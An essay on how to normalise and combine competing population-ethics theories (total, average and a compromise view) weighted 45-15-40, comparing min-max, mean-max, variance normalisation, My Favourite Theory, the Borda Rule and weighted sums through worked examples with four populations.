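Armstrong, in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, gives three of the rules a common interpretation. Min-max measures how much of their own utility someone would give up to take control of a decision from a nemesis with opposite preferences. Mean-max measures what they would give up to take control from a process that picks at random. Mean difference measures what they would give up to get the better of two randomly chosen outcomes instead of the worse. Variance normalisation doesn't fit this interpretation because it squares the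 differences.

Armstrong finds mean-max most appealing because moving the outcome from random to best is, in a sense, the whole job of an agent with a single goal. He finds it less clear why the worst possible outcome should matter, as it does under min-max, and suspects that a scale depending on it might encourage extortion.

### The four populations on each scale

If W, X, Y and Z are the only options and are equally likely to come up at random, the divisors are as follows.

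| Rule | Total | Average | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 1,500 | 99 | 1,085 |
| Mean-max | 700 | 64.5 | 387 |
| Variance | 587 | 38.7 | 414 |
| Mean difference | 650 | 39.5 | 407 |

Min-max turns the raw scores into these:

| Population | Total | Average | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 1 | 0.789 |
| X | 0.333 | 0.293 | 1 |
| Y | 0.800 | 0.101 | 0.786 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No theory ranks Y first, but Y scores about 0.8 on two of them. Here are the sums under three of the rules, with equal weights (1-1-1) and with Armstrong's weights written as 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40.

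| Rule and weights | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, equal | **1.789** | 1.626 | 1.687 | 1.000 |
| Variance, equal | **0.687** | 0.280 | 0.420 | −1.387 |
| Mean-max, equal | 0.265 | 0.486 | **0.590** | −1.342 |
| Min-max, 45-15-40 | 0.466 | 0.594 | **0.689** | 0.450 |
| Variance, 45-15-40 | −0.210 | 0.122 | **0.360** | −0.272 |
| Mean-max, 45-15-40 | −0.201 | 0.194 | **0.360** | −0.353 |

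With weights of 45-15-40, Y wins under min-max, mean-max and variance. With equal weights, W wins under min-max and variance, and Y wins under mean-max. Mean difference gives the same result as variance in both cases.

The disagreement comes from the divisors. For each of the three theories, the range is about 2.6 times the standard deviation σ, so switching from min-max to variance changes their relative scale very little. Under mean-max, the divisors vary more as a share of the range. The compromise theory scores W, X and Y fairly close together and Z far below, so its mean is closer to the top and its divisor is only 36% of its range. The average view scores W far above the rest, so its mean is closer to the bottom and its divisor is 65% of its range. Because a larger divisor shrinks the scores more, mean-max reduces the influence of the average view, the only theory that ranks W first.

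### Duplicates, reversals and irrelevant facts

Armstrong studied these rules with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, hoping to find a principled reason to prefer one. He reports that they failed, because no rule was clearly better than the others in every way. They did establish how the rules behave under several changes that seemingly shouldn't matter.

| Property | Min-max | Mean-max | Variance | Mean difference |
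|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same unit for a theory and its exact reverse | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffected by duplicated options | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unaffected by irrelevant distinctions between worlds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independent of irrelevant options | No | No | No | No |
| Immune to misreporting | No | No | No | No |

The first property is whether a rule gives a theory and its opposite the same divisor. On the total view, the mean score of the four populations is 700 below the best and 800 above the worst, so mean-max divides by 700. The opposite theory, on which lower total welfare is better, has the same scores with the signs reversed, which makes its mean-max divisor 800. The other rules give both theories the same divisor.

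Duplicated options cause more trouble. Suppose a planner lists W twice, perhaps because two departments have submitted the same plan. No theory's best or worst score changes, so min-max is unaffected. But every theory's mean moves towards its score for W. The average view's mean-max divisor falls from 64.5 to 51.6, which stretches its scores. The total view's divisor rises from 700 to 860, which compresses its scores. With equal weights, listing W twice is enough to switch the mean-max choice from Y to W.

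Irrelevant distinctions can affect variance normalisation when a person chooses a policy, meaning a plan for what to do in each situation that might arise. Suppose that two decisions are equally likely, and that the first matters only on the total view and the second only on the average view. Now suppose that the paperwork for the second decision is equally likely to be in blue or black ink. This adds policies that choose one thing if the ink is blue and another if it is black. Many of these do well for one colour and badly for the other, so the average view's expected scores are closer together. Their variance halves, so variance normalisation makes the average view count for about 41% more relative to the total view. Min-max and mean-max don't change, because the best, worst and mean scores are the same as before.

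Armstrong calls this a big worry, since the world contains too many facts like the colour of ink for anyone to list. If he is right, it counts heavily against the variance and mean-difference rules. We could decide in advance to ignore distinctions that are irrelevant to every theory, but the scale would then depend on how finely somebody has chosen to describe the world.

No rule has either of the last two properties. Armstrong reports that a method of this general kind can have them only if it lets one theory alone determine the result or sometimes picks an option that every theory ranks below the same alternative. This holds even if the method normalises each theory in light of the others.

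The first failure appears when we add a fifth population, V, with 10,000 people at welfare 1. Its total is 10,000, its average is 1, and its compromise score is 100, almost exactly the same as Z's. The average and compromise columns of the min-max table do not change, and V scores 0 in both. On the total view, V scores 1, and the range grows from 1,500 to 9,000. X drops from 0.333 to 0.056, Y from 0.800 to 0.133 and Z from 1 to 0.167. With weights of 45-15-40, the sums are 0.469 for X, 0.466 for W, 0.450 for V, 0.389 for Y and 0.075 for Z. Adding V has moved the choice from Y to X, even though V is not chosen and X and Y themselves have not changed.

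The total view has less influence over the choice among the original four now that a much larger population is available. Mean-max also moves from Y to X. Under the variance and mean-difference rules, V itself becomes the choice, because a single outlier increases a standard deviation less than it increases a range.

Misreporting scores can also easily change the result. Suppose someone who favours the compromise theory reports its scores. Under min-max with weights of 45-15-40, Y beats X by 0.689 to 0.594. If they falsely report that Y scores as low as Z on the compromise theory, the sum for Y falls to 0.375 and X wins. The same false report also makes X win under variance and mean-max. Cotton-Barratt showed that variance normalisation resists this kind of distortion when the person reporting doesn't know the other theories' scores, but in this example they do.

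Armstrong later tried to repair mean-max in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, where he concedes that its "random policy" is badly defined. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another to none, it is unclear how to count them, and a random process also includes options that are not sensible under any theory. He proposes replacing it with a random dictator, which picks a theory at random and selects that theory's top-ranked option. For the four populations, the random dictator selects Z with probability 0.45, W with probability 0.15 and X with probability 0.40. Each theory's divisor is then the gap between its best score and its expected score under the random dictator.

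Duplicating an option no longer matters, and with weights of 45-15-40 the choice is still Y. But Armstrong noticed that the method counts a view's popularity twice. With equal weights, the total view's divisor would be 833. With its actual weight of 45, the dictator picks Z more often, so the total view's expected score is higher and its divisor shrinks to 625. This raises its normalised scores by a third, in addition to its larger weight, while the average view's scores fall by about a fifth, in addition to its smaller weight. Armstrong mentioned some possible fixes but said they all introduced discontinuities.

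### The case for variance

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose choosing among the rules by asking which one satisfies a principle of equal say, which they think is a better method than counting properties. The principle is that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's decisions.

They first test the principle on an example in which Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scores run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. The absolutist theory classes almost every option as either permissible or forbidden, so the choice between lying and telling the truth spans its entire range. Under min-max, the lie is therefore as bad on the absolutist theory as the whole distance between the utilitarian extremes.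 Sophie would have to tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%. The variance and mean-difference rules do better because they take account of where all the options lie, not just the two most extreme.

Mean-max fails a different test because it treats opposite patterns of scores unequally. If a theory scores most options near the top and a few disastrously low, its mean is close to its maximum, so mean-max stretches its scores. If a theory scores most options near the bottom and a few very high, mean-max compresses its scores. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord see no reason to favour either kind of theory. The same unequal treatment leads mean-max to favour the compromise theory over the average view among the four populations.

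The first formal argument for equal variance is geometric. With two options, we can plot each theory as a point on a graph, with its score for the first option on the horizontal axis and its score for the second on the vertical. Theories that are indifferent between the options lie on the diagonal and have no influence on the choice. The further a theory lies from the diagonal, the more influence it has, so giving theories equal influence means placing them all at the same distance from it. The same reasoning works in n dimensions when there are n options. If we use ordinary straight-line distance, a theory's distance from the nearest indifferent theory is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so equal distance means equal variance.

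Other measures of distance lead to other rules. Adding up the absolute differences for each option gives a rule that equalises the average distance from the median. Taking only the largest difference gives min-max again. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct here. They defend it as the only measure that treats all directions in the space equally, which is mathematically attractive but perhaps not much of a moral reason to use it.

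The second argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election when every way the others might vote is equally likely. Suppose we know nothing about how credence is divided among theories and then add a tiny amount of credence to one of them. The chance that this reverses the ranking of two options is proportional to the gap between them on that theory, because a larger gap can overturn a larger opposing lead. If equal say means an equal chance of being decisive, the theories must be scaled so that the average gap between pairs of options is the same for each, which is the mean-difference rule.

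But how much a theory gains by being decisive also matters. Multiplying the chance of reversing a pair by the gap gives the gap squared, and the average squared gap between pairs is twice the variance. Giving theories equal say therefore requires normalising their variance. The proof needs assumptions about our initial ignorance, mainly that we have no reason to expect any option to do better than another, and that the availability of one option is no evidence about whether others are available. It also requires using the same scale to choose an option and to measure what a theory gains from the choice.

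They tentatively conclude that variance normalisation is the best statistical rule, because it is the only one that both arguments support, and in each case it follows from the assumptions they consider most natural. The second argument seems stronger, because it starts with something we might want theories to have. Neither argument resolves Armstrong's worry about irrelevant distinctions, and both work out what follows from giving theories equal say without showing that theories should have it.

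One objection to equal say is that fairness is owed to people, not theories, so if the average view implies that little is at stake in a decision, we should represent it that way. The three authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. The objection has less force on Armstrong's fuzzy reading, because each theory stands for some of the person's own judgements. Stretching or compressing one theory's scores gives those judgements more or less influence than their weight suggests.

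### One decision or all of them

Every calculation so far has normalised the scores within a single decision. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this narrow normalisation and reject it, partly because it leads to cycles.

Suppose three theories have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first ranks C above B above A, the second A above C above B, and the third B above A above C. When only two options are available, any rule can use only which of them each theory prefers, so the option with more weight behind it wins. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. A person who follows these recommendations would move from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. Riedener notes a related fault in Lockhart's principle, which can lead someone to knowingly take a course of action that is worse than an available alternative on every theory they take seriously.

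With weights of 45-15-40, the four populations produce an awkward reversal, though not a cycle. If X and Y are the only options, the average and compromise theories prefer X, which wins by 55 to 45. When W and Z are also available, all the rules choose Y.

Narrow normalisation also implies that every decision matters equally on every theory. Hedden imagines being able to create ten billion people on another planet, each a hangnail's worth less happy than the average person here. Lockhart's principle rules out saying that this choice matters far more on the total view than on the average view. Hedden doesn't claim that it matters more, since he thinks such comparisons are impossible, but he sees no reason to rule out the possibility by definition.

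The alternative is broad normalisation, which removes the cycles by fixing one scale for all decisions. It also allows a lie to be trivial for a utilitarian but grave for a Kantian. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would set the scale using the expected variance across all the sets of options a person might face, based on the probabilities the person would have given those sets before learning anything about the world.

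But broad normalisation is very hard to use. To score W, X, Y and Z, a person would have to know roughly where these populations lie among all those the person might ever have had to choose between. If these include populations of billions, a difference of 1,500 points in total welfare would be negligible, and the average and compromise theories would almost entirely determine the choice. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not a method people could follow. That is a fair reply for a moral theory, but Armstrong needs a procedure people can carry out.

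### The person's power and the date

Armstrong generally assumes min-max when he combines a person's values, because although its properties aren't especially good, no other method's are either. For each utility function, he compares the outcome if the person did their best to maximise it with the outcome if they did their best to minimise it.

Wei Dai asked whether "best" means the best the person could realistically do or the best an agent without limits could do. Without limits, a total utilitarian could take over the universe and fill it with happiness. Realistically, they might influence one eight-billionth of it, so total utilitarianism's range differs by a factor of eight billion between the two readings. For a utility function on which extra resources soon stop mattering, the factor might be only 2 or 100. The choice of reading therefore greatly changes the relative scale of the two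 functions. Armstrong first answered that either would work, then corrected himself and chose the realistic reading.

But Wei Dai replied that, on that reading, an AI would attribute different values to two people who are identical except that one is more capable. The example of V shows how this could happen. Suppose two people both give Armstrong's 45-15-40 answers. One can bring about W, X, Y or Z, and the other can also bring about V. Under min-max, the first person's values favour Y and the second's favour X, although they agree on every ethical question.

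Armstrong accepted the dependence as part of what min-max measures, which is how much difference it makes, according to a given theory, whether a person works for that theory or against it. The difference is enormous if the person is about to program a powerful AI, and Armstrong thinks the scale should include all of it. His position is consistent, but it means the scale no longer describes only what the person cares about.

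Wei Dai also asked when to fix the scale. People will learn more about the universe and what they can do in it, and each discovery would change the best and worst expected outcomes. Armstrong said his method sets the scale once and never recalculates it. Wei Dai thought it a bad sign that we would almost certainly regret the result. He suggested keeping our options open for now and treating a procedure like this as a second best, for use if time or competition forces a choice.

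In reply, Armstrong argued that the problem affects any rule that depends on differences in expected future value. Suppose one utility function depends almost entirely on what happens tomorrow, while another depends on whether someone performs the same action every day for ten years. Normalising them today will produce very different scales from normalising them in two days. One could instead normalise them at an idealised moment in the past, behind a sort of veil of ignorance, but someone would still have to choose that moment. He added that "regret" has an unusual sense here, since it concerns only the relative weights of preferences the person holds.

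Wei Dai raised the point again in response to the random-dictator proposal, this time about the size of the universe. Suppose we fix the scale while uncertain how many lives the universe can support. If we then learn that it can support far more than we expected, nearly all our effort will go to total utilitarianism, and if it can support far fewer, almost none will. Armstrong suggested normalising separately for each possible size, but immediately recognised that the resulting scores wouldn't average out to the original ones, and that total utilitarianism would have less weight in large universes and more in small ones. He said he would think more about it.

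The choice can depend on when we fix the min-max scale. Suppose we fix it when W, X, Y and Z are the only known options, and the weights of 45-15-40 select Y. Then we discover that V is possible. If we keep the old scale, V scores 9,000 / 1,500 = 6 on the total view, and its weighted sum of 2.7 easily beats Y's 0.689. If we recalculate the scale to include V, we choose X.

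## Rounding to the most frequent theory

Rounding treats the total view as the person's whole population ethics because it has the most answers, 45. The total view ranks Z first among the four populations, so rounding selects Z, which has 2,500 people at welfare 1. Rounding gives all the weight to the most frequent theory, which puts it at the opposite end of the range from equal weights.

Rounding is attractive because it needs no common scale, so nobody has to decide how many points of total welfare are worth one point of average welfare. Its ranking is also as coherent as the total view's. It contains no cycles, and the order of W, X, Y and Z stays the same when a planner lists one of them twice or discovers a fifth population.

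Rounding also gives a rarely endorsed theory no influence, however large its scores. In a sum, a theory with one answer in a hundred can settle a decision if its scores are large enough, an effect that Greaves and Ord call overpowering. But with rounding, the most frequent theory settles every decision, although it has only 45% of the answers. Rounding also reproduces that theory's faults, such as choosing Z over W, which is a small-scale version of the repugnant conclusion.

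### My Favourite Theory

A close relative of rounding in the literature on moral uncertainty tells people to follow whichever moral theory they have most credence in. Gracely, who holds that different theories' judgements can't be compared, proposed it in 1996. Lockhart later gave it the unflattering name My Favourite Theory. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the view in 2014, but Gustafsson rejected it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022).

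The standard objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose someone has 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another. A bold option scores 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, while a safe option scores 4 on both. My Favourite Theory recommends the bold option. Critics say the safe option should win because it scores three points more on the second theory and only one point less on the first. Weighted by credence, the safe option scores 4 and the bold option scores 3.4.

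Defenders reply that the three points and the one point are in different units. Dividing the second theory's scores by ten would put the bold option ahead without changing any of that theory's rankings. The complaint therefore depends on a non-arbitrary exchange rate between the two theories' units.

Their other main argument is that someone who always follows one coherent theory avoids value pumps. In a value pump, a person follows a rule's recommendations through a series of trades and ends up with something worse than they started with, according to every theory they take seriously. Many rules for combining theories can lead to value pumps. The view also matches how many people live with moral doubt, since they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly. None of these arguments depends on the favourite theory being true, so they carry over to Armstrong's case.

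The simple version needs two changes, which MacAskill (2014) describes in *Normative Uncertainty* before criticizing the result. Someone split evenly between a radical anti-abortion view and its opposite could sabotage a clinic on Wednesday and punish themselves for it on Thursday, following a top theory each time. Gustafsson and Torpman therefore require people whose top theories are tied to follow the one they have violated least recently.

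The other fix applies when options tie for best under the favourite theory. For example, the total view gives 1,000 people at welfare 1 the same score as W, so simple rounding permits either, even though W is much better under both of the other theories. Gustafsson and Torpman let the next most credible theory break the tie, so W wins. This rule makes the view less elegant but more sensible, and a designer could add it to rounding.

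### The majority against Z

Fifty-five of the hundred answers endorse one of the two theories other than the total view, and both of those theories rank Z last. Greaves and Ord raise a similar worry about someone whose favourite theory has only 10% of their credence. That person may end up with an option they are 90% sure is much worse than an available alternative.

Z loses by 55 to 45 when compared with any one of the other three populations. A defender can point out that Z still has the most first choices, because the 55 answers against it are split, with 40 for X and 15 for W. Voting theorists call an option that loses every such pairwise comparison a Condorcet loser, and a familiar complaint against elections in which each voter names a single candidate is that a Condorcet loser can win. X beats each of its rivals, by 55 to 45 against Y and Z and by 85 to 15 against W.

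Nobody has to accept this result just because the theories lack a common scale. The Borda Rule, which MacAskill defends for theories that only rank options, uses every theory's full ranking and needs no exchange rate. Under each theory, an option gains one point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above it. We then weight the points by 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 and add them. X gets 0.90, Y −0.10, Z −0.30 and W −0.50. The Borda Rule has its own problems, such as depending on which other options are available, but it shows that the lack of a common scale isn't a reason to prefer rounding in particular.

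Rounding also can't choose an option that no theory ranks first, even if that option scores well on all of them. MacAskill gives the example of a doctor with one vial of a drug and three patients, a man and two chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare matters as much as ours and that it doesn't matter at all. Splitting the drug scores 99 out of a possible 100 if chimpanzees' welfare doesn't matter and 199 out of a possible 200 if it does. Splitting it seems the obvious choice, but rounding rules this out because neither theory ranks it first.

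Y is in a similar but less extreme position. The total view ranks it second, and the compromise theory places it just behind W and far ahead of Z, but rounding never selects it when the other three options are available.

### A lead of five runs

If the hundred runs are a sample from a much larger set of possible conversations, the total view's lead may be due to chance. Each run can be scored 1 if it endorses the total view, 0 if it endorses the average view and −1 if it endorses the compromise. If the probabilities of these endorsements are 45%, 15% and 40%, the mean score is 0.05 and the variance is 0.85 − 0.05², or about 0.85. Over a hundred independent runs, the expected lead is 5, with a standard error of √84.75, or about 9.

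If those rates are exactly right, a fresh hundred runs would put the compromise theory ahead a little over a quarter of the time and produce a tie about 4% of the time. If we also allow for the rates being only estimates from the first hundred runs, the compromise would lead about a third of the time. With a thousand runs at the same rates, it would lead only about 4% of the time.

Armstrong stipulates that there is nothing left to find out, which removes this problem. The runs are then not a sample from a larger set of conversations, so there is no true rate for them to miss, and the total view's lead is exactly five.

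But the stipulation doesn't make the result any less abrupt. At 43-15-42, rounding picks 2,500 people at welfare 1. If a single answer moves from the total view to the compromise, it picks 50 people at welfare 30. Whoever chose the hundred presentations could easily have chosen a few different ones, which might have been enough to change the result. Under the min-max weighted sum, Y stays in first place even at 40-15-45.

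### Gustafsson's second thoughts

Abrupt switches also led Gustafsson to change his mind. He imagines someone with equal credence in two theories who is about to read an argument that will raise their credence in one of them to, say, 60%. If the argument favours the first theory, they will face the choice between the bold and safe options described earlier. If it favours the second, they will face the same choice with the theories' scores reversed.

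My Favourite Theory recommends the bold option both times. Suppose the first theory is true. There is a 60% chance that the new argument favours it, so always being bold has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always playing safe scores 4. The calculation is the same if the second theory is true. The person therefore knows in advance that their plan is worse than always playing safe, whichever theory is true. This objection doesn't require a common scale, because it never compares one theory's scores with the other's.

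A similar case can be built from the four populations, even if there is no true theory to discover. Suppose that a person's answers are split evenly between the total and compromise theories, and that an adviser runs new simulations before each decision, so that either theory is equally likely to lead. The current plan leads to Y, and a chance to switch to either Z or X will come up, with equal probability. An adviser that rounds accepts only a switch to Z when the total view leads, and only a switch to X when the compromise view leads.

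The result is a one-in-four chance of Z, a one-in-four chance of X and an even chance of keeping Y. The expected total is 2,100, compared with 2,200 for always keeping Y. The expected compromise score is about 798, compared with 953. According to each theory, it would have been better if the adviser had never offered to switch.

Someone who rounds once and keeps the result avoids this. Decision theorists would call that a form of resolute choice, which means making a plan and following it even when it no longer looks best. Gustafsson objects that resolute choice ignores new moral evidence and gives one moment unjustified authority over others. The person in Armstrong's example has nothing to learn, so the first objection doesn't apply there, but the second does because someone must decide which hundred runs count.

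Gustafsson shows that the Borda Rule, min-max and variance normalisation share this fault with rounding when they consider only the options available in a single decision. With two options, each follows the theory with more credence. Maximising a weighted sum avoids the problem if the exchange rates never change, even if they were set arbitrarily. He concludes that this might still be the best approach, unless rationality requires people to be certain of one moral theory, in which case none of these rules would be needed.

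### Counting theories

Rounding depends on what counts as one theory. Suppose that the 45 people-in-simulation who endorse the total view mean two different things by welfare. 25 of them mean pleasure, and 20 mean the satisfaction of desires. The two versions give W, X, Y and Z the same scores. If we count them separately, the largest group is the 40 who endorse the compromise, and rounding picks X, even though nobody has changed their mind about any of the four populations.

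Equal weighting has the same weakness. With min-max scores and three theories, W wins with 1.789. If the total view is split into two entries, its scores count twice, and the sums become 1.789 for W, 1.960 for X, 2.487 for Y and 2.000 for Z, so Y wins. The 45-15-40 weighted sum doesn't change, because the two entries' weights, 25 and 20, add up to 45. A smooth minimum doesn't change either if each theory's term is proportional to its weight.

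Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two theories are versions of the same one if and only if the person is certain never to face a situation in which they recommend different things. Someone who is happy because of a false belief can have pleasure without satisfied desire, so a theory based on pleasure and one based on satisfied desire can recommend different things. They therefore count as two theories, and rounding should pick X.

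MacAskill objects that this leaves almost no credence in any one theory. In his example, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit and a slightly smaller one that is shared more equally. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total. She has 98% credence in prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off and here favours the more equal option. But she is unsure how much more weight to give, so her credence is split among 98 versions of prioritarianism, with 1% in each. These versions disagree in a few rare cases, so the principle counts them as separate theories. Utilitarianism is then the theory she has most credence in, and she must choose the larger total although she is 98% sure that this is the wrong choice.

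### The option with most support

The obvious remedy is to count support for options instead of theories. Under the rule that Gustafsson and Torpman named My Favourite Option, a person chooses the option most likely to be right. Tracy would then choose equality. In Armstrong's case, Z ranks first in 45 of the hundred answers, X in 40, W in 15 and Y in none. The choice is still Z, and splitting the total view into two versions makes no difference, because both rank Z first.

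But this rule depends heavily on what else is available. If X is unavailable, the compromise theory's next choice is W, which it scores at 956, compared with 953 for Y. W then gets 55 answers and beats Z. So the person would choose Z when X is available and W when it isn't, even though X is not chosen in either case. The counting problem can also return if Z comes in two forms, one with slightly more pleasure and the other with slightly more satisfied desire. The two versions of the total view would then choose different forms, giving 25 answers to one and 20 to the other, and X would win with 40.

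My Favourite Option is also vulnerable to value pumps. In MacAskill's example, Ursula divides her credence almost equally among three theories, which rank four options as follows.

| Theory | Ursula's credence | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33% | A | A′ | B | C |
| Second | 33% | B | C | A | A′ |
| Third | 34% | C | A | A′ | B |

Ursula starts with A. Two theories prefer C to A, so she trades. Two prefer B to C, so she trades again, and two prefer A′ to B, so she trades a third time. She now has A′, which every theory ranks below A. If she could foresee all three offers, she would stop at C, because accepting B would lead to A′. MacAskill shows that foresight doesn't protect her from a trader who repeats each refused offer up to three times. He regards this as a problem for the rule, but perhaps not enough to reject it. The four populations don't create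 such a cycle, because pairwise comparisons consistently rank them X, W, Y, Z from best to worst.

### Whether the answer on counting works

Gustafsson still thinks the principle for telling theories apart survives Tracy's case. If the case troubles us because equality is so likely to be right, we are relying on My Favourite Option and are exposed to its value pumps. If it troubles us because the 98 versions of prioritarianism obviously belong together, there is a natural way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use that grouping instead. He adds that a theory with an arbitrary number in it may deserve to lose support to a theory without one, since arbitrariness is a defect in a moral theory.

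These replies are less convincing for Armstrong's case, because the compromise theory contains such a number, the discount factor g. If the 40 answers named many different values of g, the total view would win easily. It would win even if 90 of the hundred answers favoured some compromise, spread across many values of g, and only ten favoured the total view. A person who endorses a compromise 90 times has presumably accepted that g is somewhat arbitrary, and it seems wrong to penalise the theory for that again. Applied strictly, the principle could also leave a hundred slightly different theories with one answer each, so no theory would be the most frequent.

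Grouping similar theories together gives more sensible results, as Armstrong does when he counts 40 answers for "some compromise system". But the boundaries between groups are unclear. With g at 0.9999, the compromise theory ranks the four populations in the same order as the total view, though their rankings would differ for a large enough population. Whether such answers are counted with the 45 or the 40 could decide the result.

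Tarsney has suggested a more systematic version, which Gustafsson also discusses. It first combines all theories whose content makes their scores comparable, then follows the largest group. If we treat the total and compromise theories as comparable because both give the worst-off person full weight, their group has 85 answers. Adding their raw scores with weights of 0.45 and 0.40 gives 832 for W, 1,149 for X, 1,371 for Y and 1,165 for Z, so Y wins. This grouping deals with the split, but only by replacing most of the rounding with a weighted sum.

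## Adding the theories with weights 45-15-40

Unlike rounding, a weighted sum can select Y from the four populations, because it counts how an option does on all three theories. Write T, A and C for an option's min-max scores on the total, average and compromise theories. The combined score is:

Score = 0.45·T + 0.15·A + 0.40·C

Each theory contributes the following to the four sums.

| Population | From total | From average | From compromise | Sum |
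|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0.150 | 0.316 | 0.466 |
| X | 0.150 | 0.044 | 0.400 | 0.594 |
| Y | 0.360 | 0.015 | 0.314 | **0.689** |
| Z | 0.450 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 |

Y, with 200 people at welfare 11, has the highest weighted sum. It scores about 0.8 on both the total and compromise theories, and its poor score on the average view barely lowers its sum because that view has only 15 of the hundred answers. Z, which rounding selects, comes last.

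Moving a few answers wouldn't change this. If the average view keeps its weight of 15, Y stays first for any whole-number weight on the total view from 31 to 69. Below that range X wins, and above it Z wins.

Adopting the weighted sum means accepting fixed trade-offs between the theories. Dividing each weight by the range of its theory's raw scores shows that one point of average welfare is worth about five points of total welfare. Moving from W to Y loses 89 points of average welfare, equivalent to about 450 points of total welfare, but gains 1,200 points of total welfare. The two populations score nearly the same on the compromise theory, so Y has the higher weighted sum.

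### The analogy with expected value

In work on moral uncertainty, the equivalent of this sum is an option's expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, a person multiplies each theory's score for an option by their credence in the theory, adds the results and picks the option with the highest sum. *Moral Uncertainty*, a 2020 book by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, defends this approach.

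Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, 30% that the welfare of all vertebrates counts, 10% that the welfare of all animals counts and 20% that eating pork is absolutely forbidden. The theory she has most credence in recommends the pie, but the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably lead her to the curry. If only human welfare counts, she loses a little enjoyment by choosing it, whereas each of the other dishes might be seriously wrong.

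The main argument for the approach is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. Someone who doesn't know whether it will rain should consider how bad it would be to get wet as well as how likely rain is. Expected utility theory is the standard account of such decisions, so defenders see no reason to treat uncertainty about morality differently.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant argue in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that the analogy is weaker than it looks. Besides the lack of a common unit, they point out that a person torn between theories should look for a good compromise rather than a good gamble, as in expected utility theory.

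Armstrong's weights are probabilities of a kind, though not credences, since a randomly picked run has a 45% chance of ending in endorsement of the total view. An option's weighted sum is therefore its expected score when the theory used to score it comes from a randomly picked run. That gives some reason to use the sum if all runs should count equally, but it doesn't show that the person should maximise it. Credences raise similar questions. Riedener (2015), in *Maximising expected value under axiological uncertainty*, argues that a probability distribution over theories of value itself needs an explanation.

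### Harsanyi's theorem

A second argument for a sum does not rely on the idea that one theory is true. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked how a society should rank outcomes given its members' preferences. Pivato and Tchouante (2022) summarise his answer in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. If society and every individual in it maximise expected utility, and society ranks gambles in line with any unanimous agreement among the individuals (a condition known as ex ante Pareto), then society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. The theorem also assumes that risks have known, objective probabilities.

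To apply this to population ethics, we replace the individuals with the three theories and society's ranking with the person's combined ranking. The premises then become:

- Each theory ranks gambles by their expected score.
- The combined ranking is complete and transitive, and it too ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function.
- If all three theories are indifferent between two gambles, so is the combined ranking, and if all three prefer one gamble to another, so does the combined ranking.
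- Everyone uses the same known probabilities.

A case with two theories shows why these premises lead to a sum. Suppose one option scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 1, and a balanced option scores ½ on both. Each theory ranks the balanced option and a coin toss between the other two equally, so by unanimity the combined ranking must do the same. Since the combined ranking follows expected utility, it places the coin toss halfway between the two one-sided options. The balanced option must therefore be halfway too, with no bonus for doing reasonably well on both theories. Any rule that gives such a bonus, including a smooth minimum, violates one of the premises.

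If the weights are credences, the unanimity premise is easy to accept, because a person has no reason to prefer either of two gambles that are equally good whichever theory is true. If the weights are frequencies, it is the hardest premise to accept. All three theories then describe parts of what the person values, and someone can reasonably want something of each. They might prefer a balanced option to a coin toss that is certain to achieve nothing that one of the theories values, even though neither theory ranks the balanced option higher. Unanimity is easier to accept when the outcomes are certain. If every theory ranks one population above another, it would be strange for the combined ranking to differ.

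The person in Armstrong's example never endorses a theory that values balance. One could argue that a preference for balance is a further value and belongs in the sum as a fourth theory, but somebody else would then have to add it and choose its weight.

Another dispute is over Amartya Sen and John Weymark's objection that the theorem adds up utilities inferred from preferences between gambles, which Harsanyi never connected to well-being. Greaves defends him in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. A similar question arises for theories, because ranking outcomes by total welfare doesn't settle how to rank gambles over them. A cautious version of the total view might maximise the expected square root of total welfare. With that version in the sum, Y scores 0.704 and X 0.618, so the choice stays the same here, but it could change in other cases.

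*A fungibility theorem*, which restates a result of Armstrong's, assumes only that the person cares about several values and can choose between policies at random, not that their combined ranking is already rational. If no available policy does better than the current one on one value without doing worse on another, then the current policy maximises some weighted sum of the values with no negative weights. People whose policy doesn't maximise any such sum could therefore get more of one thing they value without getting less of another.

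Wei Dai objected that the weights can change from one set of options to the next. A bargaining rule might always pick an option that nothing else improves on, yet match different weights in different decisions. The theorem doesn't require someone who follows such a rule to adopt fixed weights. One reply is to treat all future decisions as a single policy, but the weights then depend on what the person believes when choosing the policy.

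Neither theorem singles out 45-15-40. W wins if the average view gets all the weight, X if the compromise does, and Z if the total view does. Y wins with Armstrong's weights. Both theorems therefore allow any of the four populations to win.

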